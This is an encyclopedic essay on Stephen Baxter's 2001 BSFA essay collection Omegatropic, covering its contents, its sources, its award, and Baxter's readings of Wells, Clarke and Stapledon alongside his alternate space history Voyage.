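# Stephen Baxter's Omegatropic: essays on science fiction, spaceflight and the far future

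## The book, its author and what it contains

*Omegatropic* is a collection of essays, talks, obituaries and short fiction by the English science fiction writer Stephen Baxter. The British Science Fiction Association (BSFA), a society of readers, writers and critics, published it in the summer of 2001, and it won the association's non-fiction award the following year. Most of the pieces are about science fiction and how to write it. Others are about the Moon, the space programme and the far future. Baxter wrote nearly all of them for magazines during the 1990s, while also publishing one or two novels a year. Both the essays and the novels deal with H. G. Wells's time machine, the flights to Mars that NASA never made, and the remote future of life in the universe.

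The title combines *omega*, the last letter of the Greek alphabet and an old symbol for the end of things, with *-tropic*, meaning "turning towards". Baxter had used the title in 1993 for a short story, which he reprinted in the book.

### Baxter in 2001

Baxter, born in Liverpool in 1957, took a degree in mathematics at Cambridge and a doctorate in engineering at Southampton. He taught mathematics, physics and information technology before becoming a full-time writer in 1995. The biographical entry *Baxter, Stephen 1957–* lists his contributions to the *Journal of Sound and Vibration* and the aerospace periodical *AIAA Journal* alongside those to *Vector* (the BSFA's critical journal), *Asimov's* and *Top Gear*.

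Baxter's first story, "The Xeelee Flower", appeared in the British magazine *Interzone* in 1987. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Baxter, Stephen*, most of his early short work belongs with it in the Xeelee Sequence, a future history of humanity that widens into a history of the universe; the Xeelee are the powerful aliens whom humans meet when they reach the stars. His first novels, *Raft* (1991), *Timelike Infinity* (1992), *Flux* (1993) and *Ring* (1994), are also part of the sequence. He then wrote *The Time Ships* (1995), a sequel to Wells's *The Time Machine* approved by the Wells estate, and three novels about NASA: *Voyage* (1996), *Titan* (1997) and *Moonseed* (1998). By the time *Omegatropic* appeared, he had published seventeen novels, including two for children, three about intelligent mammoths, and *The Light of Other Days* (2000), which he wrote with Arthur C. Clarke.

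Critics usually class Baxter's fiction as hard science fiction, which tries to stay consistent with known or seriously proposed science. A convention introduction to Baxter, hosted by the Swedish computer society Lysator, borrows a saying from the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford to describe him as playing "with the net up", meaning that he works within the limits of physics. The usual method is extrapolation, which means working out a possible future from known facts, causes or trends. Baxter reasons the same way from invented premises. In *Raft* he imagines human migrants in a universe where gravity is enormously stronger than in ours, and works out how living there would affect them.

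Other novels are alternate histories, set in worlds where some past event, called the point of departure, went differently. In *Anti-Ice* (1993), the point of departure is the discovery of a substance, taken from a fallen moonlet, that explodes with nuclear force when heated and can also drive spaceships. The novel is set in an England transformed by the discovery. *Voyage* stays much closer to real history. In it, the United States keeps its space effort going after Apollo and lands the first astronaut on Mars in 1986.

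Deep time means spans of millions of years or more, in the past or the future. According to SF Encyclopedia, Baxter is most comfortable writing on this scale. He returned to it in a 2003 non-fiction book about James Hutton, the eighteenth-century Scottish geologist whose work revealed the Earth's long past.

Critics differ somewhat on how optimistic Baxter's work is. The Lysator introduction places him in a tradition of careful extrapolation and ingrained optimism, while SF Encyclopedia calls him pessimistic about humanity's chances of triumphing "either on this planet or abroad", and ill at ease with the all-capable hero of American hard science fiction. These descriptions can be reconciled. The optimism in the introduction is about a universe crowded with exotic life, such as the dark-matter creatures who end up inheriting the cosmos, and such life thrives in Baxter's work even though humans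 tend to lose.

### The contents

The book has 160 pages and a cover by Colin Odell. Locus, the American science fiction trade magazine, listed it as a July 2001 publication, at £8 in paperback and £20 in hardback, available from a BSFA address in a village near Daventry. *The Works of Stephen Baxter*, on Baxter's official website, gives the month as June. The difference is trivial, and Author Wars' online catalogue entry, *Omegatropic*, cannot settle it because it takes its month from Locus.

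*Omegatropic* was Baxter's second book of essays in a year. In January Gollancz, a London trade publisher, had brought out *Deep Future*, an £18 hardback about humanity's possible futures. A society published *Omegatropic* for people who already read science fiction and in many cases wrote it.

Locus counts two stories and eighteen pieces of non-fiction. The table below covers all of them except one non-fiction piece. The grouping by kind is approximate, since an essay on building imaginary worlds, for example, may be both criticism and advice.

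| Kind | Title in the book | First printing |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | "Further Visions" | *Foundation* 65, 1995 or 1996 |
| Criticism | "Exotic Luna" | *Vector*, July/August 1998 |
| Criticism | "Cross-reference and Context" | *Omegatropic*, from two *Vector* articles of 1994 |
| Criticism | "Rebuilding the Time Machine" | *Omegatropic* |
| Craft | "Building New Worlds" | *SFWA Bulletin* 128, 1995 |
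| Craft | "Landscapes" | *SFWA Bulletin* 140, 1998 |
| Craft | "The Frontier" | *SFWA Bulletin* 146, 2000 |
| Craft | "Gadget Stories" | *Focus*, May/June 1998 |
| Craft | "Diary of a Collaborator (1)" | *Omegatropic* |
| Craft | "Diary of a Collaborator (2)" | *Interzone*, June 1996 |
| Space | "alt.space" | *Vector*, January/February 1998 |
| Space | "America's Moon" | *Foundation* 74, 1998, as "Moon Believers" |
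| Talk | "All Aboard for the Eschaton!" | *Omegatropic*, from talks of 1998 and 1999 |
| Obituary | "Bob Shaw" | *Critical Mass*, 1996 |
| Obituary | "Carl Sagan" | *Ansible*, January 1997 |
| Obituary | "Gene Shoemaker" | *Ansible*, August 1997 |
| School report | "Report of the Astronomical Society" | Magazine of St Edward's College, Liverpool, 1975 |
| Story | "Omegatropic" | Novacon 23 progress report, 1993 |
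| Story | "On the Side of a Hill" (probably) | *Jennings*, Summer 1987 |

Most of these entries come from the *Locus* author index, which lists what Baxter published or reprinted in 2001. The index mixes essays from *Vector* with new stories from *Asimov's*, and for older pieces it gives the first printing without naming the book that reprinted them. Assigning the entries to *Omegatropic* is therefore partly inference, but the inference is safe for the essays because no other book that year was likely to reprint a group of old articles from *Vector*, *Focus* and the *SFWA Bulletin*, the magazine of the American science fiction writers' association. Separate catalogue entries confirm three titles: Author Wars' *Further Visions*, *Diary of a Collaborator 1* and *Rebuilding the Time Machine*.

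The second story is less certain. It could be "On the Side of a Hill", from a magazine called *Jennings*, or "Inherit the Earth", which Gollancz printed in an anthology in 1992 and which Locus also lists. The first is more likely, because the back cover of *Omegatropic* advertised two "rare" stories, and that word suits a magazine piece like this much better than one from a trade anthology. If the guess is right, the book includes a story from the same year as Baxter's debut in *Interzone*. The unidentified eighteenth essay may be an introduction, as Locus lists one by Baxter without naming the book it appeared in.

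The oldest and oddest item is a report on his school's astronomical society that Baxter wrote when he was about seventeen. He included it alongside work from *Foundation*, the journal of the Science Fiction Foundation. Another piece, "All Aboard for the Eschaton!", takes its title from a theological term for the final state or end of history. Baxter developed it from two talks. He gave the first on 2 December 1998, as the keynote speech at a science fiction prize-giving at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona, and the second in May 1999, as guest of honour at Seccon, a convention in Stevenage.

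The three obituaries are of Bob Shaw, Carl Sagan and Gene Shoemaker. Shaw, who died in February 1996, was a Northern Irish science fiction writer. His best-known story, "Light of Other Days", is about glass that light takes so long to pass through that it shows the past. Baxter and Clarke published a novel with almost the same title four years after his death. Sagan was the American astronomer who presented the television series *Cosmos*. Shoemaker, a geologist, founded the scientific study of impact craters and taught the Apollo astronauts what to look for on the Moon. The critic David Langford published Baxter's obituaries of Sagan and Shoemaker in his newsletter, *Ansible*, within weeks of their deaths.

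Sagan's example stayed with Baxter. In an article about Jupiter on Baxter's official website, written to accompany a 2016 novel, he traces the floating creatures in *Cosmos* to a detailed study that Sagan and a colleague, Edwin Salpeter, published in 1976. He also notes how closely the creatures resemble those Clarke had already imagined in fiction. Many of the *Omegatropic* essays are about this kind of exchange between research and storytelling.

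### New work and old

Sources disagree about how much of the book was new. Author Wars counts two new essays, and complains that the back cover misleads by describing the stories as "collected here for the first time". The complaint looks unfair, because a story can appear in a magazine without having been in a collection. Locus counts three original pieces, "one based on speeches". But the Locus index lists *Omegatropic* as the first printing of three titles in the first part of the alphabet alone, and "Rebuilding the Time Machine" would make a fourth. Author Wars dates that piece to 2001 and finds it in no other publication.

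Excluding reworked pieces reconciles Locus's count of three original essays with the Author Wars count of two. "Cross-reference and Context" draws on an article of the same name in *Vector* 179 and on a second one in *Vector* 181. Michael J. Cross's index page *Vector, November/December 1994* gives the second article's full title as "Lighting the Future: The Future History of Wells's *The Time Machine*". A cataloguer could fairly call the result a revision, and excluding it leaves three originals, matching Locus. One of these, "All Aboard for the Eschaton!", began as speeches. Excluding it too leaves two wholly new essays, "Diary of a Collaborator (1)" and "Rebuilding the Time Machine", matching Author Wars. No cataloguer explains the counts this way, but it is the simplest account that makes both right.

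A reader without the book can turn to earlier printed versions of thirteen of the seventeen known non-fiction pieces, and a fourteenth draws on the two *Vector* articles. "Diary of a Collaborator (1)", "Rebuilding the Time Machine" and the finished text of "All Aboard for the Eschaton!" have no magazine version, so outside the book they are known only by title or by what others quote from them. The magazine texts may also differ from the book's. Baxter gave at least three of the old pieces new titles, and he habitually revised his work. Locus notes that parts of *Deep Future* had first come out in "substantially different versions".

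### Award and reception

*Omegatropic* was the first winner of the BSFA's non-fiction award. The award was for 2001, but the awards database SFADB, in its entry *Stephen Baxter*, lists it under 2002, the year of the ceremony. The shortlist included both books and single articles. Michelle Le Blanc and Colin Odell were nominated for a short guide to the film director Tim Burton, and Andrew M. Butler for one to the novelist Terry Pratchett. The articles were Justina Robson's "Storming the Bastille", from the website The Alien Online, and Gene Wolfe's "The Best Introduction to the Mountains", an essay on Tolkien from *Interzone*. The community was small. Odell had drawn the cover of *Omegatropic*, and Butler was one of the editors of *Vector*.

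*Omegatropic* would be ineligible under the award's present rules because the BSFA published it, and the rules bar the BSFA's own publications. They also bar collections made up wholly of previously published work, though the new essays might have satisfied that rule. It is unclear whether either rule existed in 2002, and the result shows only that nobody applied the ban on BSFA publications to Baxter.

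Reviews of *Omegatropic* are hard to find, despite the prize. Cross's listings for *Vector, July/August 2001*, *Vector, November/December 2001* and *Vector, March/April 2002* show dozens of book reviews, but none of *Omegatropic*. A connection with the magazine did not by itself rule a book out, since the July/August issue reviewed Butler's guide to Pratchett. The November/December issue reviewed *The Ant-Men of Tibet*, an anthology named after a Baxter story. The March/April issue has thirty contributions, including Langford's, on the best books of 2001. Any of them may mention Baxter's essays, but the listing gives only the contributors' names.

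Baxter meanwhile kept writing for the association. *Matrix, November/December 2001*, Cross's listing for the BSFA's news magazine, includes his column "Resonances", which in that issue discussed the attacks of 11 September alongside the flight of Apollo 13.

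## How Baxter reads Wells, Stapledon and Clarke

When Baxter writes about an old science fiction story, he tends to ask what its author could have known. He reads a tale of lunar travel from 1634 or 1901 as a record of what people then thought they might find on the Moon, and often of what they feared at home. In "The Flooding of London", an essay on his official website from around the time of his 2008 novel *Flood*, he wrote that science fiction "is always a projection of the author's own time". One of his examples is Richard Jefferies's *After London* (1885), in which the abandoned capital rots into a poisonous swamp. Baxter connects the loathing of London in the book with late-Victorian distrust of industry and with the tuberculosis that was killing Jefferies as he wrote. He also checks the natural history, and notes how precisely Jefferies describes the grasses that take over an empty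 field.

The best example of this approach in *Omegatropic* is "Exotic Luna", from the BSFA's *Vector 200* (1998). It covers about twenty works in under four pages.

### "Exotic Luna"

Baxter begins by claiming that the Moon is an alien planet orbiting the Earth, and that people fail to see it as one because it is close, familiar and obviously dead. He then sorts the stories into those where the Moon has its own life, those where visitors from elsewhere have come to it or left something behind, and those where the Moon itself has a strange origin or fate.

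The idea that the Moon had native life came first and lasted longest. The Greeks took the Moon's dark patches for seas, and Plutarch thought people lived there. In *Somnium* (1634), the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out how the sky would look from the Moon and what sort of ecology it might support. As late as 1835, the *New York Sun* caused a sensation with a hoax about lunar inhabitants. But telescopes were steadily making lunar life less plausible, and by 1870 Jules Verne let his travellers see only traces of it, in deep craters on the far side.

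In *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), H. G. Wells dealt with the Moon's lifeless surface by putting his Selenites, an insect-like people, inside it. Baxter grants that they work well within the story but finds them "rather shallowly conceived", because Wells gives little sign of an ecology that could feed them. This is a bit harsh, since Wells did supply plants that spring up each lunar morning and herds of "mooncalves" that graze on them, though that is a thin food supply for a crowded underground civilisation. Baxter thinks the Moon was already becoming a symbol of desolation when Wells wrote. In George Griffith's *A Honeymoon in Space*, from the same period, the travellers find only ruins there.

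Later writers who wanted aliens on the Moon had to bring them from elsewhere. Charles Chilton's BBC radio serial *Journey into Space* (1953–55) has aliens on the far side who mean to confine aggressive humans to Earth, and the German series *Perry Rhodan* (from 1961) begins with a starship that has crashed on the Moon. Baxter reads both as Cold War stories. He concedes that critics had a point about the fascist overtones of *Perry Rhodan*, whose hero decides the Earth's future without consulting anyone, but he thinks the story is better told than its pulp origins would suggest.

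The most famous alien visitors are Arthur C. Clarke's, who left long ago. Baxter follows their relic through nearly fifty years of Clarke's work. In "The Sentinel" (1951) it is a pyramid on a lunar mountain. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) it is a monolith, buried near the crater Tycho millions of years ago by beings who came to "uplift and tantalise us". In *3001: The Final Odyssey* (1997) humans return to the Moon to fetch a weapon from a vault a kilometre down. Baxter sees this as closing a circle, with humanity at last defying patrons it never asked for. He is describing a change in Clarke's attitude, with little reference to the science.

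Two other books show how Baxter weighs plausibility against human interest. Algis Budrys's *Rogue Moon* (1960) concerns an ancient lunar artefact that kills anyone who makes a wrong move inside it. The US Navy sends volunteers in by teleporter. The machine makes copies of people, so a man can die on the Moon, survive on Earth and go in again, but a telepathic link between the copies drives him mad. Baxter finds a teleporter in 1959 unbelievable and the prose overwrought, and says the artefact now resembles a giant computer game. He still rates the book as a chilling study of death, for which he thinks the Moon is the ideal setting, and as a forerunner of the New Wave, the more experimental and psychological science fiction of the 1960s.

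James P. Hogan's *Inherit the Stars* (1977) has the opposite strengths. Scientists find a fifty-thousand-year-old human corpse on the Moon and deduce the existence of a lost planet called Minerva. War destroyed the planet and left the asteroid belt. Its moon fell inward with a few survivors aboard, the Earth captured it, and the survivors were our ancestors. The theory also explains why the Moon's far side is more heavily cratered, since debris from Minerva hit that side hardest. Baxter enjoys the detective work but says the book "utterly lacks" foreground plot and characterisation. He also calls the idea astronomically implausible, and compares it with the "Big Whack" theory, in which a body the size of Mars struck the young Earth and the Moon formed from the wreckage. That comparison departs from his usual practice, because the impact theory became the favourite only in the 1980s, and many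 astronomers still took the capture theory seriously when Hogan was writing.

Among the stories of the Moon's fate, R. C. Sherriff's *The Hopkins Manuscript* (1939) suits Baxter's approach best. The Moon falls into the Atlantic, and the surviving European nations fight over its minerals. Because the book appeared in 1939, Baxter reads the disaster as a metaphor for the coming war. He also praises Brian Aldiss's *Hothouse* (1961), in which vegetable creatures like enormous spiders spin webs between the Earth and the Moon. Although no astronomer would accept this, Baxter calls it one of the strangest and most beautiful fates anyone has given the Moon. Yet he condemns the television series *Space: 1999*, in which an explosion sends the Moon wandering from star to star, for ignoring basic science. He evidently forgives impossible physics when the image is good enough. He criticizes both the characters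 in William Barton's *The Transmigration of Souls* (1996), which he finds adolescent, and the cosmology it borrows from the physicist Frank Tipler, which he finds absurd.

The essay closes by arguing that we feel no urge to visit the real Moon because it has always been there. If a similar world, such as Mercury, suddenly appeared in our sky, Baxter says, it would be the greatest event in history and people would clamour to go. Although the Moon is familiar, he writes, almost all of it is unexplored. It has as much land as North America, but only twelve astronauts had walked on it, "largely untrained", at a handful of sites that planners chose partly for ease of access.

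The comparison of areas is wrong, but the correct figures strengthen his point. The Moon has a radius of about 1,737 kilometres and a surface area of about 38 million square kilometres. North America, including Greenland and Central America, has a little under 25 million. The Moon's surface is about one and a half times as large, closer to the area of Africa and Australia combined.

His other supporting claims are weaker. Shoemaker and other geologists trained the Apollo crews for years, and one of the last two men to land, Harrison Schmitt, was a professional geologist. "Unexplored" can only mean that nobody has stood there, because orbiting spacecraft had photographed nearly the whole surface by the end of the 1960s. A reduced form of the argument still holds, because photographs from orbit show the shape of the ground but reveal little about what is under it. Baxter was serious about going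 back, and said in a 1999 interview with the reviewer Tanya Brown, on the *About the Author* page of his official web site, that he wanted poets, artists and "even sf writers" to go too.

The missing eighteenth non-fiction piece in *Omegatropic* could be a companion to "Exotic Luna" about Titan, Saturn's largest moon, rather than an introduction. Arthur Chappell's 2020 Goodreads review mentions good features on how science fiction has treated the Moon, time travel and Titan, and none of the seventeen identified pieces has an obvious connection with Titan.

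### Wells and the time machine

At least two, and probably all three, of the other critical essays in *Omegatropic* deal with Wells's short novel *The Time Machine* (1895). In the novel, an unnamed traveller reaches the year 802,701 and finds that humanity has divided into the childlike Eloi and the Morlocks, who live underground and eat the Eloi. He then goes on to a dying Earth under a huge red sun. "Cross-reference and Context" draws partly on Baxter's earlier article about the novel's future history. Author Wars' catalogue lists "Further Visions" under the full title "Further Visions: Sequels to *The Time Machine*", so that essay concerns what other writers did with the story. It came out in *Foundation* at about the same time as Baxter's own sequel.

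The subject of "Rebuilding the Time Machine" is less clear. The title would suit an account of how Baxter wrote his sequel, or an attempt to explain how Wells's machine might work. In early 1996 the editors of *Vector* promised an article by Baxter on *The Time Machine* for their next issue, and the essay could be based on that article.

His reason for caring so much about the novel is clearer. In a late 2010 interview for the BSFA's *Vector 265* (2011), he called it one of the first great Darwinian novels because it made readers feel "the bleak grandeur of evolution". As a student he had found that much real science had never reached fiction in any meaningful way, and he believes people cannot feel the truth of an idea until someone tells a story about it. On this view, Wells made readers feel the truth of evolution, and Baxter hoped to do the same for relativity and cosmology.

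*The Time Ships* (1995) applies this to Wells. Wells treats time as a fourth dimension along which a machine can move, and his traveller never has to wonder whether he is changing history. In Baxter's sequel the traveller sets out again to rescue Weena, the Eloi woman he lost, but cannot find the future he left because the publication of his story has altered history. The Morlocks of the new future are peaceful and learned, and they have enclosed the sun in a shell to collect its energy, an idea the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960. One of them explains the change with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which dates from 1957 and holds that every possible outcome of an event occurs, each in its own branch of history. A traveller who changes the past therefore ends up on a different branch and cannot return to the old one. Baxter told the *Vector* interviewer that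 he meant the book to push time travel and the changing of history about as far as they could go.

Baxter's review of a new scholarly edition of *The Invisible Man*, in the BSFA's *Vector 187* (1996), is a good example of his criticism of a single Wells novel. Griffin, the scientist of the title, spends eight years making himself invisible, then discovers that his clothes can still be seen, so he has to go naked in an English winter. Baxter looks closely at how Wells makes this credible. The narrator never enters Griffin's mind and hints that he has the facts from witnesses. When Griffin finally explains his process, he offers some scientific terms and a few good analogies, such as the way oil makes paper transparent, then says there is no need to go into the details. Baxter calls this "a thing of smoke and mirrors", with some admiration.

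He then lists the objections. Wells admitted in a letter that a man with transparent retinas would be blind. Jorge Luis Borges pointed out that a man with transparent eyelids could never sleep. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), added that invisibility would require altering all of the body's billions of complex chemicals, which would upset the reactions that keep it alive. Baxter thinks such difficulties explain why later writers moved to social or psychological invisibility. In Robert Silverberg's "To See the Invisible Man" (1963), for instance, the law punishes criminals by having everyone refuse to see them.

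Baxter's main complaint, however, is about the novel's tone. The first half is slapstick, which makes Griffin much less convincing to him as a vicious killer in the second. He does not count the book among Wells's finest, but he values the fear of an unseen hunter and the irony that a man who has gained enormous power is cold, hungry and sneezing.

This review is almost certainly not in *Omegatropic*. The Locus index lists Baxter's retitled essays under both their old and new names, and it has no entry about *The Invisible Man* where the title would appear.

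Baxter returned to the Selenites in a talk to the H. G. Wells Society in September 2008, no longer concerned with what they ate. In the text on his official website, he treats *The First Men in the Moon* as a story of two intelligent species who learn to talk to each other but still end in conflict after the lunar ruler hears about human wars. He argues that Wells came to long for peace among humans but thought it impossible between species. His main evidence is "The Grisly Folk" (1921), in which modern humans exterminate the Neanderthals because both want the same caves and flints. Baxter links the story to Darwin's remark that the struggle for existence is generally most severe between closely related species. The link is convincing for that story, but most of his other examples date from before the First World War, so his claim that the war did not change this part of Wells's thinking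 depends heavily on one short piece.

He also thinks these stories still influence scientists. Some people involved in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in which Baxter had begun to take part, opposed sending signals into space because they thought some aliens must be warlike. Baxter traces that expectation to Wells's Martians.

Baxter is harsher on Wells's politics. In *Lightspeed*'s *Interview: Stephen Baxter* (2016), he discusses *A Modern Utopia* (1905), where a self-appointed scientific elite runs the world and removes people it considers defective. Baxter says such thinking led to Nazi Germany, and quotes George Orwell as telling Wells that Nazi Germany was what Wells had been arguing for all his life. Orwell is less blunt in his 1941 essay on Wells. He grants that Germany had much of the planning and state science Wells wanted, but says they served ideas fit for the Stone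 Age. He is warning about who might capture a scientific state, whereas Baxter objects that no elite deserves trust and that voters must be able to remove it. Baxter adds that Wells changed his mind, and credits him for his later work on human rights.

### Clarke and the two diaries

*The Time Ships* also brought Baxter closer to Clarke. They had met in 1992, when *Raft* was up for the Arthur C. Clarke Award, and Clarke liked the Wells sequel enough to begin a correspondence. He sent Baxter a souvenir postcard of Wells. They went on to write four novels together, mostly by email and telephone. At least one of the two pieces called "Diary of a Collaborator" in *Omegatropic* is not about this partnership.

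The second diary appeared in *Interzone* in June 1996. Author Wars' *The Diary of a Collaborator* gives its subtitle as "The genesis of 'The Spacetime Pit'". According to Author Wars' *The Spacetime Pit*, Baxter wrote that story with Eric Brown, another British writer of the *Interzone* generation, and *Interzone* had printed it the month before.

The subject of the first diary is uncertain, though Clarke is a reasonable guess. The diary was new in 2001, which suggests Clarke, since *The Light of Other Days* had come out only the year before. But the numbering suggests something earlier than "The Spacetime Pit", and Author Wars' *Sunfly* shows that Baxter and Brown had already published a story together in October 1995. Baxter had also written with Simon Bradshaw, who is credited on a story from July 2001.

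"Musings on Medusa", the 2016 article about Jupiter on Baxter's official website, contains his fullest discussion of Clarke as a writer in any single essay. It accompanied *The Medusa Chronicles*, which he wrote with Alastair Reynolds as a sequel to Clarke's "A Meeting with Medusa" (1971). In Clarke's story, an explorer named Howard Falcon descends by balloon into the clouds of Jupiter and meets living things the size of whales and larger.

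The essay traces the history of fiction about Jupiter, as "Exotic Luna" did for the Moon. Early writers, who knew only the cloud tops, imagined a bigger Earth underneath. From the 1930s astronomers described a planet of hydrogen and helium under crushing pressure, and the magazine editor John W. Campbell wanted stories that respected the facts. So Clifford Simak's "Desertion" (1944) turns its explorers into a Jovian life form, and Poul Anderson's "Call Me Joe" (1957) has a disabled man operate an artificial creature on the surface by mental link. In the 1960s scientists predicted mild temperatures and organic chemicals in the upper clouds, and Clarke sent Falcon there. Baxter notices that Clarke had already written a similar descent in the novel of *2001*, where a probe falls through the same clouds and glimpses something like a mountain before the pressure destroys it.

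In the *Lightspeed* interview, from the same year, Baxter says that the idea of life in Jupiter's clouds came from Carl Sagan. But in the essay he mentions only Sagan's 1976 study, which by his own dates came five years after Clarke's story. He may have had earlier speculation by Sagan in mind.

In the interview, Baxter explains how he and Reynolds dealt with Clarke's failed forecasts in their sequel. Clarke wrote during the Apollo landings, when it was reasonable to expect people on Mars by the 1980s or 1990s and a crew at Jupiter by 2099. He also expected computers to be large single machines with personalities, like HAL in *2001*, and did not foresee a network of simple ones. Instead of changing the dates, Baxter and Reynolds treated Clarke's future as an alternate history and set their sequel in it. This is an unusually literal way of using old fiction as a record of what people thought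 possible.

Baxter also uses Clarke's life to interpret his fiction. In a tribute written after Clarke's death in 2008, he says that the wartime radar novel *Glide Path* (1963), whose hero leaves a West Country childhood behind, follows the same pattern as Clarke's larger story of humanity leaving the Earth. He also wonders whether Clarke's many unstable suns stem from a farm boy's dependence on the weather, though he acknowledges that this is speculative.

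The Clarke book Baxter most often connects with his own work is *Childhood's End* (1953), in which aliens supervise humanity while its children evolve into something else. In 2016 he described it as the story of a mother who is going to lose her son. The family is only one thread of the novel, but his focus on it shows that he takes from Clarke the use of a small domestic loss to make a very large idea bearable. He told the *Vector* interviewer that the book greatly influenced the endings of his own novels, where people facing extinction have the "cold consolation" that their descendants will be godlike.

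### Stapledon

Olaf Stapledon, the English philosopher and novelist, wrote *Last and First Men* (1930), a history of the human species over two billion years. He looks like the obvious precursor to Baxter's Xeelee books, and critics make the comparison. In the same issue of *Vector*, Jonathan McCalmont uses a passage from the end of Stapledon's novel to explain *Timelike Infinity*. The passage describes a humanity that matters little to the stars but still achieves something.

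Baxter himself has said much less about Stapledon. No identified piece in *Omegatropic* has Stapledon's name in its title. In an interview with *Vector*, Baxter named Asimov, Bradbury, Clarke, van Vogt and Wells among the authors in his school library, but he did not mention Stapledon at any point. In *Lightspeed* he praises Stapledon for writing about vast scales of space and time with the authority of science, and for imagining a future without war, but he does so while explaining Clarke's literary origins.

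The one direct influence he records also reached him through Clarke. In 2001 Clarke sent Baxter part of a letter that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had written to Stapledon in 1945. Haldane objected to a utopia whose inhabitants forget the brutality that came before them, and argued that a final utopia "must somehow redeem the past". Clarke said the phrase haunted him and asked whether it gave Baxter any ideas, and Baxter wrote the novel *Transcendent* (2005) in response.

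## How Baxter imagines a different space programme

After the last Moon landing in 1972, many science fiction writers felt they had been cheated of a future in space. Baxter shared their disappointment but doubted that they had been cheated. In two essays in *Omegatropic*, he looks at how writers dealt with the real space age, and in his novel *Voyage* (1996) he works out what it would have taken to go further.

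### Science fiction and the Moon landings

The first of these essays, "Rusting Gantries and Lawn Ornaments", appeared in the March 1996 issue of Interzone. The catalogue entry Author Wars' *Rusting Gantries and Lawn Ornaments* lists *Omegatropic* as its only other printing. The essay is separate from "alt.space" and "America's Moon", and it brings the book's known non-fiction to eighteen titles. This matches Locus's count, so the book probably has no introduction or separate essay on Titan.

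Baxter compares about forty novels, stories and films with what actually happened. Some writers predicted the hardware very accurately. In Jeff Sutton's *Apollo at Go* (1963), astronauts land in July 1969 on the Ocean of Storms, where Apollo 12 landed that November. Sutton's lander has large windows and seats, which the real one lacked, but most of the flight is close to what happened. Baxter's explanation is that NASA had already made many of its decisions by 1963 and spent much of the decade confirming them.

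Hardly anyone foresaw that the public would lose interest in space travel almost at once. Clarke came closest in "Death and the Senator" (1961), set in a 1976 where American voters ask why they are paying for it. A committee of the House of Representatives heard the story as evidence in 1972.

Later writers responded with grief or anger. Baxter admires Dan Simmons's *Phases of Gravity* (1989), about a former moonwalker whose life has lost its purpose. He is scathing about Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, who wrote *Fallen Angels* (1991) with Michael Flynn. In that novel environmentalists have taken over the Earth, science fiction fans rescue two stranded astronauts, and the Saturn V rocket has become a "lawn ornament". Baxter says the authors show no real interest in the "complex web of social, political, technical and economic forces" behind the space age. He finds more truth in J. G. Ballard's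 stories of an abandoned Cape Canaveral, although many readers had refused to call them science fiction.

His own attempt to do justice to those forces was nearly ready. A note in the same issue announces *Ares*, a novel about space flight due from HarperCollins that year. The Mars mission in *Voyage*, which HarperCollins published that November, is also called Ares.

### The argument of "alt.space"

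Baxter explained the thinking behind *Voyage* in the essay "alt.space". Cross lists it in the January/February 1998 issue of *Vector*, which was mostly about Clarke. Simon Bradshaw, who has written two alternate space histories with Baxter, quotes and summarises the essay in *Space alternate history before For All Mankind*, a revised version of a 2011 article, published in The Space Review.

In the essay, Baxter reviews other writers' alternate histories of spaceflight. He thinks some of them wrote to console themselves because the space programme had led to routine trips to low orbit instead of the promised new worlds. They saw the race to the Moon as the start of a great plan of exploration, but Baxter had come to see Apollo as "fundamentally crazy". To imagine a programme that reached Mars, he would have to "find ways to extend that craziness".

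If Apollo was a single race rather than the first step in a sensible plan, NASA had no strong reason to continue after winning. An alternate history in which NASA reaches Mars therefore needs a new reason, strong enough to make a government spend on that scale again. Removing obstacles, such as a stingy Congress or a short-sighted president, would be enough only if they had stopped an existing plan.

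NASA's budget history supports Baxter. Funding peaked in 1966 and had fallen a long way by the time Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon in 1969. James Hogan, whose *Inherit the Stars* Baxter discusses in "Exotic Luna", had already compared the race to a war in which only victory mattered, whatever the cost, in *What the American Space Effort Has Been* (1991). "Crazy" is still a loose word for this. A government that wants to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and does so, has behaved rationally by its own standards. Baxter's claim is easier to defend if he means only that such a motive cannot sustain decades of exploration.

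### *Voyage*

*Voyage* departs from real history on 22 November 1963, when John F. Kennedy survives the shooting in Dallas, disabled and a widower. The change seems at first to come just after Apollo 11, when NASA's managers are deciding what to offer President Nixon next. Hogan describes how a task group set up by Nixon produced three plans for NASA's future, one of which would have sent a crew to Mars in 1986, the year of the landing in *Voyage*. Baxter wanted a reason for the government to choose differently, so he changed history six years earlier. The reader learns that Kennedy is alive when he speaks by radio to the astronauts on the Moon. His public call for a mission to Mars persuades the government to choose Mars over the Space Shuttle.

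Bradshaw explains why having Kennedy survive wounded and out of office is cleverer than simply saving his life. Respect for the dead president helped Apollo survive the rising cost of the Vietnam War and the 1967 fire that killed three astronauts. The historian Dwayne Day has shown that Kennedy's reasons for going to the Moon were partly diplomatic and open to change, so a healthy Kennedy in a second term might have cut the programme himself. Baxter would also have had to decide what Kennedy did about Vietnam. A wounded Kennedy out of office keeps the reverence and gives the Mars project a living champion, while leaving the rest of the 1960s much as they were.

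The scheme has a weakness that follows from Baxter's own argument. Rivalry with the Soviet Union drove Apollo, and by 1969 the United States had won. Kennedy's moral authority has to replace that rivalry for the next seventeen years. He could plausibly have swung a close decision in 1969, but it is much less likely that his influence would have protected the budget through the recessions and changes of president that followed.

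Baxter then extrapolates from NASA's actual plans. The agency studied Mars missions at length in the late 1960s, and he imagines how its engineers would have put those studies into practice, including the accidents. Several characters are thinly disguised real people, such as the project manager Bert Seger, who is based on Joe Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft. In a short memoir for the magazine *Reactor*, Baxter recalls being eleven when Apollo 11 landed, and says that his research for *Voyage* included the newspaper cuttings he kept then and a cardboard kit for following the mission.

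The novel opens with the launch to Mars, then alternates between the flight and the years of preparation, so readers know from the start that the geologist Natalie York will join the crew. The suspense lies in how she gets her place. Attentive readers may also notice that some people and machines from the earlier years are missing from the later ones, and guess why.

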